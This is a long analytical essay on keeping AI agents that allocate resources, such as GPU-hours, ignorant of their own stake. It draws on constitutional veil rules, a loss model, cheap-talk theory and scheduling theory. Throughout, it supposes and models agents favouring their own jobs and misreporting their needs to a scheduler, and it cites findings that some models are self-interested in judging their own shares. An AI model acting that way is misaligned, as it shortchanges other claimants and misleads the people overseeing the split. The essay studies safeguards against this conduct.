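# The capability cost of withholding stake information from AI decision-makers

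## What an allocating agent can be kept from knowing about its own stake

AI agents are programs, today usually running on large language models, that take actions on a user's behalf. When an agent divides something scarce, such as computing time or money, among claimants that include itself, the designer can withhold stake information as a safeguard, keeping the agent from knowing some facts about its own position until it has decided. An agent that cannot tell which choice would benefit it has less chance to favour itself, but it may also decide worse, because a good decision often depends on those same facts.

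Suppose a coordinating agent has 100 GPU-hours to divide between two jobs that could together use more. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the graphics processors that run most AI work. One job is the coordinator's own, a batch of simulations that its user wants. The other belongs to a second agent, which is training a small model for somebody else. The coordinator picks the split, and both agents must accept it. The coordinator is therefore both a claimant and the *allocator*, the agent that decides who gets which resource or task. Its *stake information* is what it knows about its own needs, constraints and role in the decision.

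A claimant's *need* is how much of the resource its work requires to succeed. The training run may be worthless unless it reaches its last step, while the simulations merely get noisier with every hour cut. A coordinator that knows this can avoid stopping the training run just short of the end. But it can also overrate the harm of a little noise in its own results and pad its estimate of what it needs to be safe.

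A *constraint* is a limit on a claimant, such as its remaining budget, deadline, skills or context length (how much text a language model can take in at once). In a test setting from *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), each agent sees its own stock of time and GPUs, which the others cannot see, and only part of the shared budget. The agents have to talk before they can tell whether the team has the resources for a proposed division of tasks. A coordinator that knows the deadlines can run the urgent job first. It can also emphasize its own deadline, or notice that the other agent cannot wait and will accept a bad split.

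*Role* means which of the claimants the allocator is. Knowing it has some legitimate uses. The coordinator knows its own job at first hand, so it can judge how far to trust the estimate for that job, and it can volunteer to shrink its own batch. For most purposes, though, the best split between a training run and a batch of simulations doesn't depend on who owns which. If the role is withheld, the coordinator still sees the needs and constraints of job A and job B, but it doesn't know which job is its own, so self-interest gives it no reason to favor either.

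*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model agents that trade with each other. Information supports "value discovery" when it helps agents find a deal that benefits the parties, and "value capture" when it helps one agent get more of the gains for itself. The same figure often serves both purposes. A buyer's agent needs its user's top price to decide when to walk away, and a seller's agent that learned that price would know how far to push.

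*Self-favouring* means choosing differently because of which claimant one is, with the facts otherwise the same. A coordinator that takes 80 of the 100 hours for its own job has favoured itself only if it would have given another agent fewer hours for the same job. An experimenter can check this with a *role-swap test*, by giving a model the same case from opposing roles and counting the changed answers.

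### Ways of withholding

*Role masking* withholds the least information. The designer shows the coordinator every claimant's needs and constraints but not which claimant it is. For example, the coordinator may know how many hours job A needs by Thursday and job B needs by Friday, and that one of the jobs is its own. *Full withholding* also hides the claimants' needs. The coordinator then knows little more than that there are two claims on 100 hours, so it has little reason to depart from an even split.

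Full withholding looks like vandalism at first, given that role masking already removes the temptation. The reason to consider it is *leakage*, which happens when the allocator works out its hidden role from other information. The coordinator has perhaps spent the morning writing simulation code, and the code is still in its context. Strip the names off the jobs and it may still recognise the one with the odd memory requirement. Any detail about the jobs that would help it allocate is also a possible clue. (Hiding the needs while leaving the role visible would be a poor compromise. The coordinator would lose the means to split the hours sensibly and keep the motive to take more of them.)

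*Delayed disclosure* reveals the role only after the allocation is final. In the GPU case, role masking would nearly always become delayed disclosure, because the coordinator must eventually learn which job is its own in order to run it. If the coordinator can reopen the split after learning its role, masking only postpones the problem.

Constitutional law has the same family of devices. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) defines a veil of ignorance rule, or veil rule, as one that suppresses self-interested behaviour by making decision-makers uncertain how the benefits and burdens of their decision will fall. One way to do that is to keep them from knowing who they are, as in the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, where people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will occupy. This is almost exactly role masking, because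 on Vermeule's reading the decision-maker knows how a choice will affect A and B but doesn't know whether she will be A or B.

The other way is to let people know who they are and make it unclear who will gain more. Real constitutions mostly do this, since officials usually know their own identities and interests. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a congressional pay rise takes effect only after the next election of representatives, so a member who might lose the seat might be voting the money to a rival. (That is a different sort of delay from delayed disclosure. The Amendment postpones the effect of the decision, and delayed disclosure postpones the knowledge.)

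Designers of AI systems are better placed than constitution writers to use Rawls's version of the veil of ignorance, because they write the prompt. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a wealthy person behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of wealth to reason from, whereas a language model has no single human biography to suppress. It also warns that a model without a human identity may still have a cultural standpoint. But the coordinator's stake comes from its deployment, and the files, tools and earlier messages in its context carry traces of that deployment.

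### Withholding, lying and recusal

Keeping the coordinator ignorant is different from telling it something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing it is Riga. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so keeping someone ignorant doesn't count. Chisholm and Feehan disagree, and class preventing someone from gaining a true belief as "negative deception". Mahon holds that secrets involve no deception, but argues in *Secrets vs. Lies* that keeping one still needs a moral justification, though a weaker one than a lie needs.

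Whether the coordinator is deceived or only uninformed depends on the wording of its prompt. "One of these jobs is yours, and you will learn which after you decide" withholds which job is the agent's, while "You are a neutral planner with no job in the queue" is false. Leaving the subject out altogether is a less clear case, because an agent that reads only about two jobs may well conclude that neither is its own. The distinction also matters in practice, since an agent that knows it is missing a fact can look for a split that would be tolerable either way, while an agent with a wrong fact will plan around it.

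A designer could instead ensure that the decider has no stake. Vermeule distinguishes veil rules, which make the decider uncertain who will benefit, from conflict-of-interest rules, which make her certain that she won't. Recusal replaces the decider. A judge with a financial stake in a case does not hear it, and when the US Senate tries a president, the Chief Justice presides in place of the vice-president, who would succeed a president who was removed. An eligibility rule keeps the decider but bars her from the benefit. In 1791, the members of the French Constituent Assembly voted to make themselves ineligible for the first legislature under the constitution they were drafting.

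In the GPU case, recusal would mean handing the split to a third agent with no job in the queue. If nothing else ties that agent to either claimant, it is a *disinterested allocator*, one that gains nothing from any possible allocation and can safely see all the information. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) puts language models in roughly this position: in each round of a simulation, the model picks which of several smaller models will carry out a task, and it does not compete for the tasks itself. Erdogan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for bargaining, in which a mediator holds the exact values and constructs an agreement without revealing them to the negotiating agents. An eligibility rule would instead let the coordinator decide but bar its job from this pool of hours. That would protect the other agent but leave the coordinator's simulations with no hours, which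 is a bad outcome if somebody needed them.

On Vermeule's account, recusal suits cases where replacing the decider takes little money or effort, and a veil rule can make sense where barring the decider from the benefit would have too great a drawback. Recusing an allocating agent means bringing in a third agent, which costs money to run, needs a briefing, and has no first-hand knowledge of either job. It may also turn out to work for the same user as one of the claimants.

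The disinterested allocator also lets us isolate *capability cost*, the task performance lost because the allocator lacks information, apart from any effect on its bias. If hiding the job sizes from an agent with nothing to gain makes the split worse, the whole loss is capability cost. Hiding both the job sizes and the role from the coordinator can have two opposing effects. The coordinator has less information, which hurts performance, but it is also less able to favour itself, which may help. Vermeule finds the same trade-off between information and neutrality among officials. If the results don't change, the two effects may have cancelled out.

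### No agreed neutral split

People don't agree on what a neutral split of the 100 hours looks like. One could defend an even split, a split in proportion to need, or the split that gets the most valuable work done, and these will often differ. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which lists the sharing of computing clusters among the standard problems of fair allocation, notes that no single formal criterion of fairness is universally accepted. If there were an agreed neutral split, hardly any of this would be necessary, because someone could compute it and compare the agent's split with it.

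This disagreement lets an allocator with a stake defend whichever rule favours it. It can argue for proportionality when its job is big and for equality when its job is small, and either argument will sound reasonable. It may even believe the argument it makes. Vermeule cites research on self-serving bias, in which people's honest judgements of what is fair drift towards what suits them.

Masking a coordinator's role removes its reason to choose whichever criterion favours that role, even if nobody has settled which criterion is right. Vermeule defends veil rules in constitutions on similarly modest grounds. Theorists dispute whether an impartial chooser would maximise average welfare or protect the worst-off, but a veil rule only has to prevent decisions that every such theory condemns, such as officials voting themselves money. A masked coordinator still has to apply some criterion, and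 masking doesn't supply one. *Justice After Identity* notes, in discussing Rawls, that unknown identity does not by itself establish priority for the worst-off. A designer who cares which criterion the coordinator applies has to state it in the prompt.

### Why language models now face such choices

Language models already allocate resources in ordinary products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a user's question among subagents, which search in parallel. Such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write) as a chat, so the division of effort costs money. Early versions sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple query, and the engineers added rules to the prompts for how much effort a question deserves. In *FutureWeaver* (2025), an orchestrator assigns subtasks to worker agents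 until it reaches a final solution or uses up a fixed compute budget. In *ZEBRA* (2026), an allocation agent divides a sum such as ten cents among the phases of a job, including planning and implementing.

None of these allocators has an obvious interest of its own. Each divides a budget among parts of a single task, and if it wastes some of that budget, poor judgement is a more likely explanation than self-interest.

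An allocator has a stake when it has work of its own or works for one of the claimants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that an agent with a task may do it alone or pass it to other agents, at different expected costs. They think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect that to change once agents act for different people and organisations whose objectives the others don't know. Even without a hidden agenda, the coordinator with the GPU-hours could tilt the split just by faithfully serving its user, who wants simulations. Some models may need less of a push than that, since Han and colleagues found them more self-interested than people when judging their own shares. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) works out a simpler case, in which an agent picks its own model and token budget and the client sees only the finished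 output.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent whose aims may differ and who knows things the principal doesn't. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that systems of language-model agents fit this description. A supervisor doesn't automatically see what its sub-agents have read or how they reasoned, and reading all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. If their goals also diverge, the result is "agency loss", a gap between what the principal intended and what the system did.

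The remedies Rauba and colleagues discuss, such as closer monitoring and incentives to report truthfully, give the principal more information or change which actions benefit the agent. Withholding stake information instead limits what the agent knows. A designer can try it by editing a prompt, without reading the agent's reasoning or knowing its goals.

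## A model of when ignorance costs more than the bias it removes

Someone who is choosing for herself has no reason to turn down free information, since she can always ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell gave this idea a general form in the early 1950s. Take two sources of information, one of which is a garbled copy of the other, so that anyone holding the original could produce the copy by adding noise. Blackwell proved that everybody does at least as well on average with the original, whatever they are trying to achieve. (The theorem assumes that reading costs nothing and that the reader draws the right conclusions.)

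If an allocator shares the designer's goal, hiding the job sizes from it can't improve the expected result. But Blackwell's guarantee concerns the decider's own goal. A coordinator that wants a few extra hours for its own job also does better, by its own measure, with more information, and it may use an exact figure to give its job exactly the extra hours it wants.

So a designer has to compare two amounts: how much worse the split gets when the coordinator has to guess, and how far self-interest moves the split when the coordinator doesn't. A small model of the GPU-hours case gives both.

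### The GPU-hours case in numbers

The coordinator splits 100 GPU-hours between its own simulations and another agent's training run. Suppose the ideal share for the coordinator's job, meaning the share that is best for everyone concerned, is equally likely to be 30 or 70 hours. If the job gets *s* hours when its ideal share is *x*, the social loss is (*s* − *x*)². An error of 10 hours in either direction gives a loss of 100, and an error of 20 hours gives a loss of 400.

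The coordinator picks the split that minimises (*s* − *x* − *b*)², as if its goal were *b* hours more than the ideal. The extra hours could reflect a habit from training or loyalty to its user, and the calculation is the same either way.

With everything known, the coordinator takes *x* + *b* hours and the loss is *b*². If *b* is 10, it takes 40 hours or 80, depending on the need, and the loss is 100. If *b* is 30, it takes 60 or 100 and the loss is 900. (For larger biases it would run into the 100-hour limit, so the formulas below are for biases up to 30.)

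Now hide the need but leave the role visible. The coordinator's best guess at its ideal share is 50, so it takes 50 + *b*. With *b* at 10, it takes 60 hours, which is 30 too many if the ideal was 30 and 10 too few if the ideal was 70. Those errors cost 900 and 100, an average of 500. With *b* at 30, it takes 80 hours, and the average of 2,500 and 100 is 1,300. In general the expected loss is

½(20 + *b*)² + ½(*b* − 20)² = 400 + *b*².

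Under role masking, the coordinator sees a job A with an ideal share of 30 hours and a job B with an ideal share of 70, and either is equally likely to be its own. Say it gives A *s* hours. If A is its own job, it would like A to have 30 + *b*. If B is its own, it would like B to have 70 + *b*, which leaves 30 − *b* for A. Its own expected loss is therefore

½(*s* − 30 − *b*)² + ½(*s* − 30 + *b*)² = (*s* − 30)² + *b*².

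The coordinator can't change the *b*² term, and the other term is smallest when A gets exactly 30. The coordinator therefore picks the ideal split purely out of self-interest, and the social loss is 0.

Under full withholding, the coordinator splits the hours evenly. Each job is 20 hours from its ideal share, and the loss is 400 regardless of the bias.

| What the coordinator knows | Expected loss | *b* = 10 | *b* = 20 | *b* = 30 |
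|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs and role | *b*² | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Role only | 400 + *b*² | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Needs only (role masking) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither (full withholding) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

If masking isn't available, the choice is between showing everything and hiding everything. They do equal damage when *b*² = 400, or *b* = 20. Compared with hiding everything, showing everything does a quarter as much damage if the coordinator wants 10 extra hours, and more than twice as much if it wants 30.

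The 400 is the variance of the ideal share (its average squared distance from the mean of 50), and 20 is its standard deviation. With other numbers too, hiding everything beats showing everything when the bias exceeds the standard deviation of the ideal share. Hiding information therefore does less harm when the jobs have similar ideal shares. If the ideal share were either 45 or 55, for example, the standard deviation would be 5, and a bias of 6 hours would be enough to make hiding everything better.

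Setting *b* to 0 gives the capability cost, which is 400 for hiding the needs and nothing for hiding the role.

Hiding only the needs is the worst option in every column, because the loss from guessing and the loss from bias add up. With *b* at 10, the bias reduces the error from 20 hours to 10 when the coordinator has guessed too low, which lowers the loss by 300. But when the coordinator has guessed too high, the bias increases the error from 20 hours to 30, which adds 500 to the loss. Each case occurs half the time, so the average loss is 100 higher than with an even split. A designer could hide only the needs by accident, by trimming the job details to shorten a prompt while leaving the owners' names in.

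The squared loss is also an assumption. It penalizes small errors lightly, which suits simulations that only get noisier with fewer hours. It fits the training run poorly if the run is worthless unless it finishes, because then taking two hours too many from it can do as much damage as taking twenty.

### When the role leaks

Suppose the coordinator works out its masked role with probability *p* and then takes its *b* extra hours, and otherwise splits the hours as before. The expected loss under masking rises from 0 to *p*·*b*². Masking still beats full withholding, which has a loss of 400, as long as *p* < 400/*b*².

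With a bias under 20 hours, this holds even if the role leaks every time. A coordinator that wants 10 extra hours and always infers its role produces a loss of 100, well below 400. With a bias of 25 hours, masking is better if the role leaks in fewer than 64% of cases, and with a bias of 30 hours the limit is about 44%. The experiments on language models in a later section address how often real models infer a masked role.

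Often the coordinator will have only a hunch about which job is its own. If it puts the chance that job A is its own at *q*, its best choice is to give A an extra (2*q* − 1)·*b* hours, which is zero at *q* = ½. With a bias of 30 hours, a coordinator that is 75% sure gives its favourite an extra 15 hours, for a loss of 225. One that is 90% sure gives 24 extra hours, for a loss of 576. An even split is better once the coordinator is more than about 83% sure. The loss is just as large when the hunch is wrong, since the extra hours are misallocated either way.

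Full withholding can also leak the coordinator's role. The coordinator may recognise its own job from a file name even when it can't see how many hours either job needs, which puts it in the worst row of the table. If this happens with probability *r*, full withholding has an expected loss of 400 + *r*·*b*². Suppose the bias is 30 hours, the role leaks 60% of the time under masking, and hiding the needs cuts that to 30%. The expected loss is then 540 under masking and 670 under full withholding. At this bias, full withholding would have to cut leakage by more than 44 percentage points to do better than masking.

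### What makes masking free

Masking doesn't reduce the coordinator's capability in the table because of two assumptions. First, the goal treats claimants alike, so the best split depends on what each job needs, not whose it is. Second, those needs can be written down, so the list of jobs contains everything the coordinator would otherwise have known about its own jobs.

Suppose first that the goal treats claimants differently. For example, the coordinator's user has paid for priority and is entitled to *d* hours more than the needs alone would justify. A masked coordinator can't identify which job should get those hours, so it splits by need, for a loss of *d*². An unmasked one gives its user's job the priority hours and then adds its bias of *b* hours, for a loss of *b*². Masking is better only if *d* is smaller than *b*. With a bias of 10 hours, masking is better for an entitlement of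 5 hours (a loss of 25 against 100) but worse for one of 15 (225 against 100).

The designer can often repair this by listing the entitlement as a fact about the job. If job A is listed as "paid for priority", the goal is again impartial between claimants, since any job with that label would get the same hours. But the label may also reveal which job is the user's, if the coordinator knows that its user pays for priority and sees only one such job.

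A user who hired the coordinator as an advocate may think its job is to get the extra *b* hours. They count as a bias in the model because loss is defined from the standpoint of everyone who shares the pool, and a designer has to decide whether that is the right standpoint.

Now suppose the needs can't be fully written down. The coordinator has learned roughly how many hours its simulations need by watching them run, but the figure on the list is off by *e* hours, as often too high as too low. A masked coordinator works from the list, so its loss is *e*². A coordinator that can see its role can use what it knows, but it also takes its extra hours, so its loss is *b*². Masking is better if *e* is smaller than *b*. In the extreme case, the list contains no useful information, the coordinator's best guess is 50 hours for each job, and masking is equivalent to full withholding.

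First-hand knowledge can also reveal the coordinator's role. If the coordinator remembers that its job needs about 30 hours, and the list shows one job at 30 and another at 70, it can tell which job is its own. The 0 in the table therefore holds only if the coordinator learns the needs only from the list.

The result also depends on the bias being the same size whichever job is the coordinator's. Suppose instead that the coordinator pads its own job's ideal share by a fifth, which is 6 hours for the smaller job and 14 for the larger. With masking, it gives the smaller job 26 hours instead of 30, because it might own the larger one. The loss is 16, compared with an average of 116 when everything is known, so masking still removes most of the loss.

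### Lost information and lost motivation

Lawyers have argued over the same trade-off without quantifying it. In his 2012 essay *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule calls the maxim that no one should be a judge in their own case a half-truth. He argues that impartiality is one good among several, and that institutional designers are often right to give some of it up. Two of the losses he discusses, of information and of motivation (which constitutional writers call "energy"), also apply to allocating agents.

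The information cost explains, for example, why one might let US state legislators draw their own districts. They have an obvious interest in the result, but they also know their constituencies, and defenders of the practice say much of this knowledge comes from experience and is hard to pass on to an independent commission. In the model, this knowledge is the *e* missing from the list. Similarly, a US federal judge rules on motions to disqualify herself, partly because a second judge would not know the background of the case.

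Knowledge and self-interest also tend to go together. Vermeule points out that people with a stake in a decision have the greatest incentive to learn about it. He discusses regulators with close ties to the industry they regulate, citing *Efficiency and Conspiracy* (Levmore 1998), an article on conflicts of interest and anti-nepotism rules. Such regulators are more likely to have an agenda, but in a complicated field they typically also have specialised knowledge that the agency needs. So a designer shouldn't count on finding an allocator for the GPU-hours that has a small *b* and also knows what the list leaves out, because the agent that knows most about the simulations is probably the one running them.

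An argument from lost information can explain almost any arrangement, though. Vermeule gives the example of juries, where modern rules exclude people who already know about the case, while medieval English rules drew jurors from the locality. One can say that the modern rule puts impartiality first and the medieval rule put information first, but if the rules had come in the opposite order, one could have explained that just as easily. The 2012 essay concedes that nobody can say in the abstract how to balance the two, and that designers will often have to rely on informed guesswork.

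The model helps a little here by making the information argument falsifiable. Someone who defends showing everything to a self-interested allocator when masking isn't possible is claiming that the variance of the need exceeds *b*². The framers of a constitution could hardly check this, but an engineer who can run the same allocation hundreds of times has a better chance. A later section explains how to estimate both quantities.

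The argument from energy is that people with a stake have a reason to get things done. Vermeule thinks it's a fallacy to assume that self-interested action must be bad for society. Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court justice, argued that each house of Congress should judge the qualifications of its own members because no other body would have the same motive to guard that house's independence. James Madison went further and wanted the ambition of one branch to check the ambition of another. Vermeule doubts that this works, because officials may pursue their own interests or their party's instead of their institution's.

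In the model, masking the coordinator's role does not reduce its incentive to find out the needs, because one of the two jobs is still its own. Suppose the needs are not on a list and the coordinator has to look them up. If it knows its role, looking them up cuts its own expected loss from 400 to 0. If its role is masked, the same effort cuts that loss from 400 + *b*² to *b*², so the gain is still 400. A third agent with no job in the queue gains nothing from looking, and will do it only if it has another reason to, such as its instructions.

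So with two claimants, lost motivation is an argument against recusal rather than against masking. With ten jobs in the queue, it would be an argument against masking too, since any job the coordinator investigates is probably someone else's. It is unclear how much this matters for language models. A model that gets all the needs in its prompt has little to investigate, but an agent that must choose how many log files to open before it splits the hours could well stop early.

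Vermeule also advises designers to check what protections they already have before adding another. The delegates at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 let members of Congress set their own pay, in part because some of them expected public scrutiny to keep it down. Roger Sherman worried that the legislators would set it too low.

The model can represent both points. If an audit, or the other agent's right to refuse the split, cuts the coordinator's bias from 30 hours to 10, the loss with everything visible falls from 900 to 100. The loss under full withholding is still 400, so withholding reduced the loss before the change but increases it afterwards. Sherman's legislators have a negative *b*. A coordinator that tries too hard to look fair and takes 10 hours too few causes the same loss as one that takes 10 too many.

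### When a less informed adviser serves better

In the cases so far, the coordinator makes the split itself, and hiding its needs from it while it knows its role is the worst option. That can change if the coordinator only advises and someone else decides.

Suppose a neutral scheduler sets the split after the coordinator has reported its need. The scheduler knows that the ideal share is either 30 or 70 hours but can't check which. If the ideal share is 30, a coordinator with a bias of 10 hours wants 40. Reporting 30 leaves it 10 hours short, while reporting 70 gives it 30 too many, so it reports truthfully, the scheduler sets the right split, and the loss is 0. A coordinator with a bias of 30 hours wants 60, which is closer to 70 than to 30, so it reports 70 whichever share is ideal. The scheduler then learns nothing from the report and falls back on an even split, at a loss of 400. The coordinator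 stops reporting truthfully when its bias exceeds 20 hours, half the distance between the two possible reports.

The coordinator with the small bias is honest only because it cannot exaggerate a little. Suppose instead that the ideal share is equally likely to be any number of hours from 0 to 100, and that there is no upper limit on what a job can receive. A coordinator that knows its ideal share is 41 hours would like 51, and could say 51.

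*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this kind of situation, in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone), the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the true value lies in. With a bias of 10 hours, the coordinator can credibly convey only whether the ideal share is above or below 30 hours. The scheduler then gives it 65 hours or 15. At exactly 30, the coordinator would like 40 hours, which is equally far from both. The average loss is about 308, compared with 833 if the scheduler gets no report and 100 if the coordinator makes the split itself.

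The scheduler can do better still by limiting what the coordinator knows. Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, showed that a sender passes on the best information when its own information is imperfect. Dessein (2002) showed that a principal whose preferences are close enough to an expert's does better to delegate the decision to a perfectly informed expert than to ask for its advice. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, found that asking for advice becomes the better choice if the principal can limit the precision of the expert's information, even without learning what that information is.

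Suppose the coordinator can learn only which of five bands its ideal share is in: 0 to 20 hours, 20 to 40, and so on. If the band is 40 to 60, its best guess is 50 and it would like 60. Reporting that band honestly gets it the midpoint, 50 hours. Claiming the next band up would get it 70, which is just as far from 60, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The scheduler therefore gets an honest report, and the only loss comes from not knowing where in the band the ideal share lies. That loss averages 33, a third of the loss from delegating to a fully informed coordinator.

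*Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) gives the general condition for this example. Any two neighbouring bands must together be at least four times as wide as the bias. Otherwise, their midpoints are so close that there is an incentive to exaggerate. Bands can therefore help only if the bias is less than a quarter of the whole range, or 25 hours here. For small biases, the best bands leave a loss of about *b*²/3.

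The same paper shows that the principal can do better by letting the expert learn in steps. In Ivanov's example, on the scale of our 100 hours, the bias is about 21 hours. With a single test, the scheduler does best by letting the coordinator learn whether its ideal share is above 50, which leaves a loss of about 208. With two tests, the coordinator first learns whether the share is above 86. If it reports yes, it gets 93 hours and the process ends. If it reports no, it learns whether the share is above 43 and reports again, getting 64 hours for a yes and 21 for a no. The loss falls to about 133.

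A coordinator whose ideal share is below 86 could claim at the first test that it is above. But it would then get 93 hours whatever the second test showed about its need. At that point it would like 64 hours on average, so it does better to wait for an allocation that depends on what it learns. Ivanov suggests a similar procedure for weapons procurement, where the military tends to want costlier weapons than Congress does. Congress would prescribe field tests at successively lower temperatures, and the military would report after each one.

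These schemes depend on the principal keeping the decision. If the coordinator sees only the five bands but makes the split itself, it takes the midpoint plus 10 hours, and the loss is 133 rather than 100. The scheduler also needs to know the bias roughly to choose the bands. With a bias of 15 hours instead of 10, a coordinator in the 40-to-60 band would prefer 65 hours and so would claim the band above. Ivanov also notes that if each test uses enough resources, one round with several cutoffs can beat a long sequence of tests.

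Giving the scheduler better information of its own, such as records of past jobs, can also backfire, though it seems a safer remedy. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when a receiver has access to better outside information, strategic senders reveal less in some settings, and the receiver can end up worse off.

Finally, the principal has to control what the expert knows. Ivanov reports that an earlier scheme of his, which could in theory extract the whole truth, may break down if the expert already knows whether the value is above or below some level. The step-by-step tests still work in that case. But a coordinator that wrote its own simulation code may have a good idea of how many hours it needs before any test is run, and the scheduler can't remove that knowledge.

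## Compute scheduling when job sizes are unknown or self-reported

Scheduling theory can measure the effect of missing information without knowing how likely each possible need is, which the GPU-hours model required. It compares a scheduler that knows how long every job will take with one that doesn't, and measures how much worse the second can do on the least favourable set of jobs. Neither scheduler has a job of its own to favour, so the whole gap is capability cost.

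*Nonclairvoyant scheduling* (Motwani, Phillips and Torng, 1994) is motivated by time-sharing computers, which have to respond quickly to many users without advance information about what their programs will do. A "nonclairvoyant" scheduler finds out a job's length only when the job finishes. Every job eventually gets all the time it needs, so the scheduler only decides which jobs wait, whereas the coordinator divides a fixed pool of hours. The usual measure is total completion time, the sum of the times at which the jobs finish.

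### What not knowing the lengths costs

When job lengths are known, a scheduler can minimize total completion time by running the shortest job first, because a short job delays the others only briefly. If the lengths are unknown, the scheduler can use round-robin, which switches rapidly between unfinished jobs so that each gets an equal share of the machine.

Suppose two jobs each take one hour. If they run one after the other, they finish after one hour and two hours, so their completion times total three hours. Under round-robin, both finish after two hours, for a total of four, so one user waits an extra hour and the other gains nothing.

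Since the jobs are equally long, the scheduler could have achieved a total of 3 without knowing their lengths, by running either job to the end and then the other. But if it does that with a 10-hour job and a 1-hour job, and happens to start with the long one, the jobs finish after 10 and 11 hours, for a total of 21. The best order gives 12, and round-robin gives 13. If one very long job ran ahead of 99 very short ones, the total would be nearly 100 times the best possible. Round-robin protects against this, but it added an hour to the total in the first example.

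Motwani and colleagues proved that for *n* jobs of unknown size on one machine, round-robin's total completion time is at most 2 − 2/(*n* + 1) times the best possible, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio. This ratio is 4/3 for two jobs and about 1.82 for ten, and it approaches 2 as *n* grows.

The limit comes from how any two jobs delay each other. When the shorter one goes first, only the longer one waits, for the length of the shorter one. Under round-robin they run side by side until the shorter one finishes, so each delays the other by that length. This doubles the total waiting time but not the running time, so the total stays below twice the best. The ratio is highest when all the jobs are equally long, because waiting is then the largest share of the total. With *n* one-hour jobs, the best schedule has *n* hours of running and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 hours of waiting.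 Doubling the waiting gives *n*² hours in all, which is 2 − 2/(*n* + 1) times the best total.

No other deterministic rule can do better, because for any such rule there are job lengths that suit it badly. If the scheduler has run for an hour and each job needs only a moment more than the work it has already received, all *n* jobs finish at about the one-hour mark, and their finishing times add up to about *n* hours. A scheduler that knew the lengths could do the same work one job at a time. Even in a random order, the finishing times would then add up to (*n* + 1)/2 hours on average, and dividing *n* by this gives the same limit.

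The worst-case limit is a poor guide to round-robin's performance when a few jobs contain most of the work, but a good one when there are many jobs of broadly similar size. With nine 1-hour jobs and one 100-hour job, the best total is 154 hours and round-robin's is 199, which is 29% more, against a limit of 82% for ten jobs. The gap is small because the long job's own running time makes up most of the total, and round-robin doesn't add to it. With 100 jobs whose lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few several times the average), round-robin's expected total is about 96% above the best, against a limit of 98%.

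The limit also assumes that all the jobs are present at the start and that the scheduler can pause them without overhead. If it can't pause them at all, no rule can guarantee that the long job won't run before the 99 short ones. If jobs keep arriving, the natural measure is flow time, the time between a job's arrival and its completion. According to *Delayed-Clairvoyant Flow Time Scheduling via a Borrow Graph Analysis* (2026), Motwani and colleagues showed that the ratio for flow time can reach the length of the longest job divided by that of the shortest. If jobs range from one minute to ten hours, the ratio can reach 600.

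### Estimates as partial disclosure

A designer can also partially disclose job lengths by giving the scheduler estimates of them. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, assumes that a machine-learning model has predicted each job's length, perhaps from its past behaviour. The scheduler receives these predictions without any measure of their accuracy.

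Running the jobs in order of predicted length is ideal if the predictions are right, but has no useful guarantee if they are wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore combine it with round-robin. Their scheduler gives a fraction λ of the machine to the job with the shortest predicted length and divides the rest equally among all the unfinished jobs, including that one. With λ at ½ and two jobs, the favoured job gets three quarters of the machine and the other gets a quarter. These are the total completion times for the examples above, in hours:

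| Rule | Two 1-hour jobs | 1 and 10 hours, order predicted correctly | 1 and 10 hours, order predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Shortest predicted job first | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Preferential round-robin, λ = ½ | 3.33 | 12.33 | 15 |

The mixture gets most of the gain from a good prediction and avoids most of the damage from a bad one. Its total is at most (1 + λ)/(2λ) times the best possible total if the predictions are perfect, and at most 2/(1 − λ) times the best possible total however bad they are. These guarantees are 1.5 and 4 when λ is ½, and 1.125 and 10 when λ is 0.8. The second guarantee is always worse than round-robin's 2, because the round-robin part of the schedule uses only part of the machine.

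The mixture did better than its guarantee in a simulation. Kumar and colleagues drew 50 job lengths from a heavy-tailed distribution and added random errors of various sizes to the predictions. The lengths ranged from 1 to 22,352 time units and averaged 2,168. Running the shortest predicted job first did very well when errors were small but deteriorated quickly as they grew. The mixture with λ at ½ was no worse than round-robin even when errors were very large.

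Later researchers have looked for the best possible trade-off between the two guarantees. If a designer insists on coming within 1% of the best total when the predictions are right, bad predictions could make preferential round-robin's total 102 times the best. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, worked out the exact trade-off for two jobs, and their argument implies that with many jobs no rule could get this figure below about 7. Five years later, the best known rule had only lowered it to 101.

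Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, settled the question for rules without random choices, and the answer is about 10. The designer chooses a limit *R*, and the scheduler follows the predicted order as fast as it can while keeping its total so far within *R* times the best possible total if every unfinished job ended at that moment.

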